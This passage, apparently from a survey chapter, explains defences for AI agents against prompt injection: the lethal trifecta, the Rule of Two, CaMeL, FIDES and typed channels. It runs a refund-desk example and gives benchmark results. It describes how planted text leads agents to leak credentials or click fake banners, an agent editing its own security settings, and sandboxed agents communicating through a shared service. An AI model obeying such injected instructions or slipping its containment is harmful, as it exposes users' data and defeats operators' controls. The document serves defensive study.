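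A list of valid paths also wouldn't catch every attack, because a path, like a single call, can be proper or harmful depending on its arguments. At the refund desk, the agent can call `read_ticket`, `get_order` and `send_email` in that order to answer an honest customer, or, with a different order number and address, to send a stranger's order details to an attacker.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a follow-up to Christodorescu and colleagues' study, compares ordinary access control to a gate that determines whether an agent may use a resource but doesn't control where the data goes afterwards. Some designs, such as CaMeL and FIDES, therefore track the data itself. This is harder inside a model than between services, because a cautious tracker has to label each output with every source in the context. Once the agent has read enough sources, all its outputs have the same labels.

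A cruder approach avoids tracking by limiting which kinds of tool an agent can have at the same time.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three capabilities in one agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to content that an attacker could have written
- a way to communicate with the outside world

If an agent can read private data, read text from strangers and send messages out, an attacker can plant an instruction in that text that leads the agent to collect the data and send it out. This kind of theft fails if the agent lacks any one of these abilities. For example, an agent that reads private files and strangers' emails but can't contact anyone has no way to deliver the data.

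Each tool may be well scoped, so reviewing tools one at a time can miss the danger of combining them. Willison is particularly worried about the Model Context Protocol because it encourages users to combine tools from different suppliers. When researchers found such flaws in products from Microsoft, Google, Slack and other companies, the vendors usually fixed them by closing the channel through which data could leave. No vendor can do this for a user who connects one company's email tool to another's file tool.

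Sometimes a single tool server provides all three capabilities. GitHub's official MCP server could read both public issues, which anyone can write, and the user's private code. It could also create pull requests, which are proposed changes that can be visible to others. Outward channels are easy to overlook. An agent that loads an image from a web address contacts whoever runs the server at that address, even if none of the agent's tools has "send" in its name.

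The refund agent has the full trifecta. It can read strangers' text with `read_ticket`, read private data with `get_order`, and write to anyone with `send_email`. The general gateway policy doesn't prevent a leak, but the narrow policy for the cracked-lamp ticket does, because it lets the agent send private data only to the customer it concerns. The agent still has all of its tools, so careful limits on arguments can make a dangerous combination of tools safe if somebody designs the limits together.

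### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's warning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

Property C is broader than Willison's third capability, so the rule also covers an agent that deletes records without sending anything. If a task requires all three properties, Meta wants the agent supervised, either by a person who approves its actions or by another reliable check.

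Meta's example is an assistant that summarises a user's email and sends replies. It has all three properties, and its developers could remove any one of them:

| Properties that remain | Restriction |
|---|---|
| B and C | The assistant reads mail only from trusted senders. |
| A and C | The assistant has no real private data, as in a test environment. |
| A and B | The assistant writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft. |

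Each restriction has a cost. An assistant that ignores unknown senders isn't much use to somebody who gets most of their work that way.

An agent may also change its combination partway through a session. It could search the web with A and C, then permanently give up outside communication before opening internal systems. It has to give up outside communication first because the text from the web is still in its context.

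Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege, not a substitute. It doesn't prevent mistakes by the agent, and a user may approve a harmful action without reading it. Willison also objected in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that A and C can do harm even without B. Suppose an agent reads product reviews and can remove abusive ones. It has no private data, but a malicious review might lead it to remove honest reviews. Meta could answer that the review system is sensitive, in which case the agent has all three properties. The rule's strictness then depends on what a developer counts as sensitive.

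The refund agent breaks the rule however the rule is interpreted. To comply, the shop could have an employee approve every refund and email, but that would remove much of the benefit of having an agent. It could also split the work between agents that each have only two of the properties.

### Counting the routes out

The benefit of dividing the work depends on what the agents pass to each other. Suppose the shop also has an office assistant with five private sources, such as staff files and supplier contracts, and four outward channels, such as email and web requests. If one agent has access to everything, private data could leave by 5 × 4 = 20 routes, where a route is a pair of one source and one channel.

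The shop then divides the tools between two agents:

| | Private sources | Outward channels | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Agent 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Both | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The shop still has all of its sources and channels, but 11 of the 20 routes are gone. This holds only while the agents don't communicate. If agent 1 sends free text to agent 2, the text could contain anything agent 1 has read. Agent 1's three sources then connect to agent 2's three channels, adding 9 routes for a total of 18. If agent 2 also sends free text back, its two sources connect to agent 1's single channel, and all 20 routes are open again.

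A better division gives one agent all five sources and the other all four channels, which leaves no routes while the agents are separate. The agent with the channels can send free text to the agent with the sources without opening a route. But a free-text message in the other direction restores all 20 routes, so the shop would have to control that direction carefully.

The count treats all routes as equally serious, but a route from the payroll to the open web matters more than one from the staff rota to a supplier's inbox. To use a route, an attacker also needs a way to get instructions to one of the agents. The count is still useful because it shows that splitting an agent can achieve a lot or nothing, depending on a message channel that may not appear in any tool's policy.

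Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes a 2025 demonstration of this by the security company PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's coding environment. The main agent could read credentials and code in the user's workspace, and it could direct a browser sub-agent that could visit outside websites. Together, these permissions exposed the credentials and code.

### Combined permissions across many agents

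Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) points out that delegation between agents can contain a weakness or amplify it. With two agents, a developer can work out by hand which will happen. Parisel's *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes a method for companies with many agents.

Parisel draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first could significantly influence the second. This requires a meeting point, meaning that the first agent can write to something the second reads, or that the two can exchange messages. Parisel treats every message channel as two-way, because a reply or a returned file can carry instructions back. Under this assumption, the office assistant has all 20 routes as soon as agent 1 delegates anything to agent 2.

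An agent's effective autonomy is the set of its own permitted actions together with those of every agent it can reach by following the arrows. If A(V) is the set of actions permitted to agent V, then

E(U) = ⋃ A(V), over U itself and every agent V that U can reach.

To judge how wide this set is, Parisel arranges the company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at depth 0 and smaller units below it. If the smallest unit that contains two resources is at depth D, the distance between them is

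sensitivity factor × 2^−(2D + 1),

where the factor ranges from 1 to 2. Two resources in the same finance team, at depth 3, have a basic distance of 1/128. A resource in finance and one in engineering have only the operations division in common, at depth 1, so their basic distance is 1/8. A company then sets a budget, the greatest distance that may separate any two actions in one agent's effective autonomy.

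Agents can each stay within this budget and still be unsafe together. In Parisel's main example, a requesting agent writes evidence to a review queue. An approving agent reads the queue and decides whether to release something to the requester. The greatest distance for either agent is 1.75 × 1/8 ≈ 0.22, below the budget of 0.5. But the requester supplies the evidence for its own approval, so the approval isn't an independent check. Parisel calls this decision manipulation.

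The method also flags cases where an agent can both approve another agent's access and influence what that agent does with it. It flags connected agents too, if they can together reach two areas the company requires to be separate, such as financial controls and live software.

Decision manipulation could easily occur at a refund desk with two agents if the second approves refunds based on the first one's summaries. The shop could reduce the risk by having the second agent read the order record itself.

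Parisel presents the method as a way to find arrangements that deserve review. An arrow means that influence is possible, not that any data or instruction has travelled along it. The distance also doesn't distinguish between reading a resource and deleting it. Parisel applies the method only to an invented company, so we don't know how many false alarms it would raise in a real one. It would probably raise many, because it treats every channel as two-way, which links most agents in a company that uses channels heavily.

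But counting shared resources as meeting points seems well justified. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident at OpenAI in which agents in separate sandboxes communicated through a shared service meant only to supply software packages.

### Eleven attacks on real products

Christodorescu and colleagues examined 11 attacks on agent products and identified the security principles that each one broke. The last column below follows the classification in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which covers the same attacks:

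| Product | What the attack exposed | Permission that allowed it | Broke least privilege? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | emails and other private data | searching the user's data while handling an outsider's message | yes |
| Devin, a coding agent | the agent's files | making any network port on its machine public | yes |
| Devin, in a separate attack | stored passwords and keys | contacting any server | yes |
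| Cursor, a code editor | project secrets and cloud credentials | reading files outside the current project | yes |
| Claude Code | secret keys in a project | running one network command without approval | yes |
| Agents that operate a computer | control of the computer | copying text from a web page into a terminal | yes |
| ChatGPT's Mac app | the user's later conversations | saving memories from outside content and contacting any server | no |
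| Amp, a coding agent | control of the developer's machine | editing its own security settings | no |
| DeepSeek | the user's account | producing output that the browser ran as code | no |
| Command-line tools that use language models | the clipboard and other data | sending control codes to the terminal | no |
| ChatGPT Operator | personal details | using other sites where the user was signed in | no |

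All 11 attacks broke secure information flow, the principle that controls where data may go, but only six also broke least privilege. In the other five, the agent's permissions were no broader than they should have been, so scoping permissions would leave nearly half of such attacks possible.

The true share is probably smaller, because the classification defines excess privilege narrowly. The text of *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that ChatGPT's Mac app broke least privilege, since it could contact any server even when the user's request didn't call for it. Operator didn't need the user's account on another site to investigate an issue on GitHub. Amp had to edit the project's files but not its own security settings. If excess privilege includes every permission that the task doesn't require, these three attacks also depended on it. The remaining cases are DeepSeek and the command-line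 tools, where the main fault was that other software treated the model's output as commands.

The score of 11 out of 11 for information flow is also hard to interpret. The classification counts an attack as a breach of information flow if private data leaks or if the agent accepts instructions from an unknown source. Every prompt injection meets the second condition, so the high score isn't surprising. Christodorescu and colleagues chose the cases as illustrations, so the proportions may not hold for attacks in general.

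Claude Code's developers had required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but they missed a network command that looked harmless. A coding agent often has good reason to read a project's settings, but reading them and then running that command exposed the keys. Similarly, closing three of the office assistant's four channels still leaves five of the 20 routes open, one from each private source.

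The Cursor attack worked only if the developer had switched off some or all confirmation prompts. Permission to read files and permission to act without asking may each have seemed reasonable when the developer granted them.

### What limits on single tools can bound

Whether limits add up depends on the kind of harm. Let h(X) be the greatest harm that a set of calls X can do. The limits on two sets X and Y add up if

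h(X ∪ Y) ≤ h(X) + h(Y).

Financial losses usually add up in the same way whatever order the calls are made in. If a shop limits an agent to 50 refunds of at most 200 dollars each, it can't lose more than 10,000 dollars on refunds.

Leaks violate this condition. Reading a customer's record does no harm if the data isn't shared, and sending an email does little harm if the agent knows nothing private. Doing both can cause great harm even when h(X) and h(Y) are close to zero. Approvals have the same problem, since a request and an approval may each be harmless until one agent influences both.

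Scoping each tool still limits what can leak, as long as the tools enforce their own permissions. Connected agents can't leak data that none of them can read, or send it through a channel that none of them has. Within that limit, the shop should assume that data from any source could reach any channel, unless something else controls what the agents pass on.

The number of routes is the number of sources multiplied by the number of channels, so removing excess privilege eliminates a larger share of the routes than of the permissions. Suppose the office assistant doesn't need two of its five sources or two of its four channels. Removing them leaves 3 × 2 = 6 routes instead of 20, which is a 70 per cent reduction from removing less than half of the permissions. The shop can't remove the other six routes this way, because the assistant needs those sources and channels to do its work.

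## Putting fixed structure back around the model

AutoArmor can list a service's calls because programmers wrote them in its code. Several designs give agents a similar fixed structure by setting the important steps of a task before untrusted text can influence those steps. The agent loses some freedom to change course, but its operator gets limits that hold whatever the text contains.

The simplest version is plan-then-execute, which Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, illustrate with a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a boss called John Doe. Before it opens the calendar, the model commits to two calls:

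1. `calendar.read(today)`
2. `email.write(…, "john.doe@company.com")`

The software then runs these calls and no others. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, because the model chose the calls and the recipient before reading the entry. The agent's needs can therefore be known before the risky part of the task begins.

The body of the email has no such protection. The model writes it after reading the calendar, so an injection there can change the body to anything. A short plan can also be dangerous if its commands are flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a plan limited to `find` and `mv`, where an injection could still make the agent search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

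### CaMeL: one model plans, another reads

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), turns the plan into a program. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent between two models. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe it, the system works like this:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees the untrusted text that tools return.
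2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, it calls a second model, which has no tools. The interpreter stores this model's answer in a variable.
4. The interpreter keeps a record for every value of where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their records.
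5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, its arguments and their records, and allows or refuses the call.

Suppose a user wants to tell Bob about a meeting, and Bob's address is somewhere in a chat channel. The planning model might write:

```
messages = read_channel("general")
address = ask_reader("Find Bob's address", messages)
send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

If somebody posts an instruction in the channel to delete files, nothing happens, because the program contains no such call and the reading model has no tools. But if somebody posts a false address for Bob, the program would run as written and send the message to the attacker. A policy can prevent this by checking the record of where `address` came from and refusing recipients from untrusted sources. The policy would also refuse the message if the posted address were genuine.

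Protecting private data also requires the records. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a plan reads Alice's private notes and an outsider's email, has the reading model draft a reply from both, and sends the reply to the outsider. An instruction in the email can make the reading model copy the notes into the reply. If the interpreter treats every answer based on the notes as private, a policy can block the reply.

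CaMeL partly meets all four conditions. Strangers' text stays out of the planning model's context, and an engineer can read the program to see what the agent needs. The records make requests easier to judge, since a policy can check whether an amount came from an order record or a customer's message. They also track data across calls, so a policy can catch a harmful combination of a read and a send.

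CaMeL still checks each call only when the program reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues consider a security team's rule that nobody may cut a computer off from the network without approval. If a program lacks the approval step, CaMeL detects this only at the last call, perhaps after hours of analysis. Their extension, CaMeLoT, converts the program into a table of states and moves, much like eMicro's, and checks every path before making any call. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes the path to the planning model, which can repair the program. The table simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe program.

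### FIDES: labels that follow the data

FIDES, a Microsoft design, lets the model choose one call at a time, which suits tasks whose steps aren't clear at the start. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists the people who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part is, and only people who may read every part may read the whole:

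{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

FIDES stores untrusted data, such as an email, in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, so that one untrusted email doesn't make everything the model writes untrusted. The model can pass the variable to a tool without seeing its contents. One policy requires consequential tool calls to come from a trusted context, and another allows data to go only to people who may read it.

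Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to create the event:

1. The agent fetches the emails, and the software stores their text in a variable.
2. An isolated model reads the text and reports whether it contains a meeting request. It can answer only true or false.
3. The agent looks at the answer. If it is true, the isolated model extracts the date, time and participants into a second variable.
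4. The agent passes the second variable to the calendar tool.

The planning model has received one bit of information about the emails. That bit is untrusted, but it can't contain an instruction, so a policy can reasonably let the agent act on it. An attacker could still get a bogus meeting into the calendar.

FIDES helps most with readable requests and cumulative limits, because the checker can use its labels to see where data came from, and the labels stay attached as data moves from one tool to the next. The guarantee covers only direct copying of data, so someone who can see which calls the agent makes may still infer a little about what it read. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would block almost every outward call once the agent had read something private.

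### Channels that carry a few bits

The true-or-false answer in FIDES is an example of a typed channel between models. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets a reading model send an acting model only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. The paper's shopping agent has to consider product reviews, which anyone can write. The reading model gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. If a review tells the agent to buy something else, that instruction can't reach the acting model, which receives only the two scores.

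The influence of such a channel has an upper limit. If each answer is one of N values, then k answers carry at most k × log₂ N bits:

| What the reading model may return | Most bits in one answer | Most bits in 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| true or false | 1 | 50 |
| one of four categories | 2 | 100 |
| two scores from 0 to 10 | about 6.9 | about 346 |
| 100 characters of ordinary text | about 657 | about 32,800 |

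One bit is enough to decide whether a company makes a large payment, so limiting bits doesn't limit harm. Small answers can also combine to reveal a secret. A 16-digit card number holds about 53 bits, so 27 answers with four options each could encode one if the reading model knew the number and an attacker could observe the answers. Jacob and colleagues restrict the length of lists for a similar reason. A developer should also limit how many questions the acting model may ask.

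No injection succeeded against the protected agents in the three case studies, which covered shopping, scheduling and fixing software bugs. The study did not cover misleading content, so a fake review that earns a high score would not count as an attack.

### AgentSandbox: a new agent for each task

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes AgentSandbox, a design meant to keep an instruction planted during one task from affecting the next. A long-lived agent keeps the user's profile and never deals with outside services. It starts a short-lived agent for each task, and the system discards that agent afterwards.

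The short-lived agent begins with no personal information. A component called the data minimizer gives it only what the task seems to need, such as travel dates and a budget for a trip to Paris. A firewall forces messages to and from outside services into fixed formats, and a filter checks the results before the long-lived agent receives them. If a compromised flight search tool takes over the short-lived agent, the attacker gets only that task's data and loses control when the task ends.

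This separates tasks quite well. It is less reliable at working out what a task needs, because the data minimizer follows prompts that the system keeps revising based on how well earlier tasks went. That saves people from writing rules by hand, but a learned rule can be wrong, and only the firewall's rules are fixed.

### The refund desk, built a third time

At the refund desk, the trusted request is the same for every ticket: handle it according to the shop's rules. A planning model that never saw the tickets would write much the same program each time. The shop can therefore have the program written once and ask a programmer to check it:

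1. Fixed code takes the order number from the contact form and looks up the order.
2. A reading model without tools receives the customer's message and returns one of four categories: arrived broken, wrong item, changed mind, or something else.
3. Fixed code applies the shop's rules to the category, the delivery date and the price. It pays the refund, refuses it or sends the ticket to an employee. "Something else" always goes to an employee.
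4. A second model writes the reply from the order record, the category and the decision. It never sees the customer's message. Fixed code sends the reply to the address on the order.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the precaution in step 4 for customer service chatbots, where the person making the request may be the attacker.

A customer's message now has at most 2 bits of influence, however persuasive it is. On ticket 5190, the customer falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved a refund on a 70-day-old coffee machine. No category grants an exception, so the ticket either counts as a change of mind, which the code refuses after 30 days, or goes to an employee who can ask the supervisor. But if the customer falsely writes that the machine arrived broken, the reading model returns that category and the code issues the refund.

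The honest customer with the cracked lamp and shade gets worse service than from a free agent, because the form has room for only one order number and no category covers a second order. An employee has to handle the request. The shop could add another field and reuse the rule about matching email addresses. That change is easy once somebody has thought of it, but each new kind of case requires another change to the program. The desk is a microservice again, with a language model in two of its steps, which is probably the better design for a job this repetitive.

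### What the tests found

In 2025, Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Excluding cases that the benchmark had misjudged, they found that an ordinary agent without policy checks carried out 152 injected tasks. FIDES carried out 21 with its policy checks off and none with them on. Hiding untrusted text therefore stopped most attacks, and the policies stopped the rest.

The price was lower task completion without any attack. The second column of the table gives the share of tasks in which the right calls depend on what the agent reads along the way:

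| Type of task | Next step depends on reading | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 5% | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 10% | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Slack | 43% | 93% | 20% | 48% |
| Banking | 44% | 99% | 38% | 53% |

FIDES's completion rate was 16 percentage points lower than an unchecked agent's on office tasks and about 46 points lower on banking and Slack tasks, which depend far more on reading. Some of the gap arose because GPT-4o had trouble using variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks.

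Tests of CaMeL in *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) show a similar pattern. The paper found that in 97 of AgentDojo's 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack, the attack needs a tool call or file that the user's task would never involve. A fixed program generally defeats these attacks without any policy, but the other 47 could succeed within the program. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 runs of ordinary tasks, about half as many as with policies off.

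*SecureClaw* (2026) tested CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, and CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Progent and SecureClaw's own system each completed 59, though some attacks succeeded against Progent. The test used an adapted version of CaMeL, so CaMeL's developers might get better results.

CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL without policies on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which several agents work on industrial maintenance. Task completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

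These two models also resisted nearly all the attacks without CaMeL. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 1.5 per cent of attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5, compared with 36.1 per cent against the older GPT-4.1. The benchmark can therefore show little benefit from CaMeL for the newest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that these results don't show general immunity, because a large public competition found successful attacks on every frontier model it tested. The case for using CaMeL with a strong model depends mostly on attacks that aren't in the benchmark.

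CaMeL also costs more to run because it uses more tokens, the fragments of text by which providers usually charge. According to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended GPT-4o agent on the median AgentDojo task.

### Gaps at the edges

Several CaMeL agents together can be less safe than one alone. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each of three agents its own CaMeL protection, using GPT-5.2 and no policies. The user asked the agents to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. A coordinating agent included the summary in its request to a notification agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user. The planning model then wrote a program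 that sent the data to both Julie and the attacker.

Every agent had followed its own program. The failure came from passing untrusted text where the next agent expected instructions, as the refund desk's two agents might do by including a malicious ticket in a summary. The remedy is to split each request into an instruction, which must not depend on any tool's output, and a set of variables that the receiving planner can't read. With this change, no attack in the benchmark succeeded on any of the five models, and task completion on AssetOpsBench fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

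Attackers can also exploit tool descriptions, because CaMeL and FIDES both assume that these are trustworthy. If the shop connected a malicious translation server, its description could influence the planning model before the program existed. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) addresses this with a separate defence that plans in isolation. On AgentDojo, the defence used about 1.45 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and 0.4 per cent of attacks succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

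The tracking can also have flaws. Garby and colleagues show that CaMeL can lose track of a secret when a program skips a line. A program of this kind reveals whether a bank balance is high:

```
unset = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold: unset = False
if unset: rich = False
if rich: send_email("The balance is high")
```

If the balance is high, CaMeL marks `unset` as secret. The program then skips the line that would change `rich`, so CaMeL never marks `rich` as secret and allows the email to be sent. An attacker would struggle to exploit this because the planning model doesn't read the attacker's text. But the planning model might write such a program by accident. Garby and colleagues built an alternative and used the proof checker Lean to prove its tracking sound.

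### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

The most serious objection to setting the program in advance is that the steps of many tasks become clear only along the way. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this caused most of CaMeL's failures on ordinary tasks. A CaMeL agent can follow only the branches that the planning model included, whereas an agent without a fixed program can add a call after an unexpected result.

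One response is to have the planner anticipate more situations. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planning model writes branches for situations such as a cookie banner covering the page, and a second model identifies which situation has arisen. The average program had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the system kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of frontier models. That is more than one might expect from a planner that can't see the screen, but it is still a large loss for users who need the work done.

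Adding branches can also defeat the purpose of fixing the program in advance. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. Garby and colleagues saw CaMeL's planning model write a loop that could call any tool requested in the file. The program was fixed, but whoever wrote the file could choose the actions, and two attacks succeeded with CaMeL's policies turned off.

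The other response is to let a person vouch for the text. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, a successor to FIDES that can ask the user to endorse untrusted data. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten tool calls individually. But if an attacker has added an eleventh item, a careless endorsement covers that too.

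### Permitted steps with wrong values

A fixed program also doesn't guarantee that the values in it are right. In an attack they call branch steering, Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The program already had a step for dismissing cookie banners, so the agent clicked the advertisement and opened the attacker's site. Because of the semantic gap, a policy has little to check in a click. The researchers also tried two defenses, comparing the screen with the page's code and asking a second model, and designed an attack to get around each.

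With ordinary tools, a policy can accept each important field only from a trusted source, as *Beyond Instruction Override* suggests. This works until the user deliberately gives authority to an untrusted source. Garby and colleagues' own agent, which lets the planning model endorse data, failed in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked it to make a payment by following the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. Blocking all payments based on files would have stopped the attack, but it would also have kept the agent from doing what the user asked. CaMeL's developers encountered the same case and excluded it from the attacks their system is meant to stop. A ceiling on payments would at least limit the loss.

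### Who writes the rules and who approves exceptions

Somebody has to write the policies and label the data. CaMeL also needs a description of what each tool returns, since the planning model writes code to handle results it will never see. Developers can do much of this once for each tool. Costa and colleagues covered all four of AgentDojo's environments with three general policies. These policies blocked some legitimate tasks, which FIDES therefore failed.

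Letting users write the rules looks riskier. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), the approval rate for overreaching actions was 26.4 percentage points higher when users wrote policies than when they decided case by case. A broad rule can allow an action that the user would have refused if asked.

But people often approve individual prompts out of habit. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) studied 16 people, of whom 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts and only 3 read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, for example showing a command but not its effect on the user's files.

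Kolluri and colleagues reply that labels make approval more meaningful by reducing how often the agent asks. They also argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to secure designs. Researchers had tested FIDES and CaMeL without human help, but compared them with unprotected agents that in practice would need approval for every consequential action. Counting those approvals changes the picture. With o3-mini on AgentDojo, they found:

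| Agent | Approvals needed across completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| The same agent with labels and policies | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

This is a good argument for an operator who would otherwise require approvals, but it doesn't apply to one who would let the agent run freely and accept the risk. No real users saw the prompts counted in the table, so it can't show whether users would read the remaining ones more carefully.

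### Where flexibility matters least

The loss is small when the user's request already determines the actions and untrusted text only has to be summarised, sorted or passed on. Kolluri and colleagues tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which agents comment or vote on posts while other posts contain injections. No attack succeeded, and the agent never needed approval. With all four models, it completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent. With o4-mini, it completed 63.9 per cent of the Reddit tasks, compared with 36.1 per cent for the ordinary agent, because injections could no longer distract the planning model.

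Repetitive jobs such as the refund desk also lose little, since programmers can add the common exceptions over time. Open-ended work, such as finding the cause of a software fault or carrying out somebody else's to-do list, loses the most because each result may change what the agent should do next.

Restrictions also prevent some completions that the owner would not have wanted. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) tested policy checks on everything that passes between agents and their tools. With the checks in place, the share of requests the agents fulfilled fell from 79.1 to 60.9 per cent across four models. However, many of the original completions had been unsafe, and the share of runs that were both safe and useful rose by about 20 percentage points.
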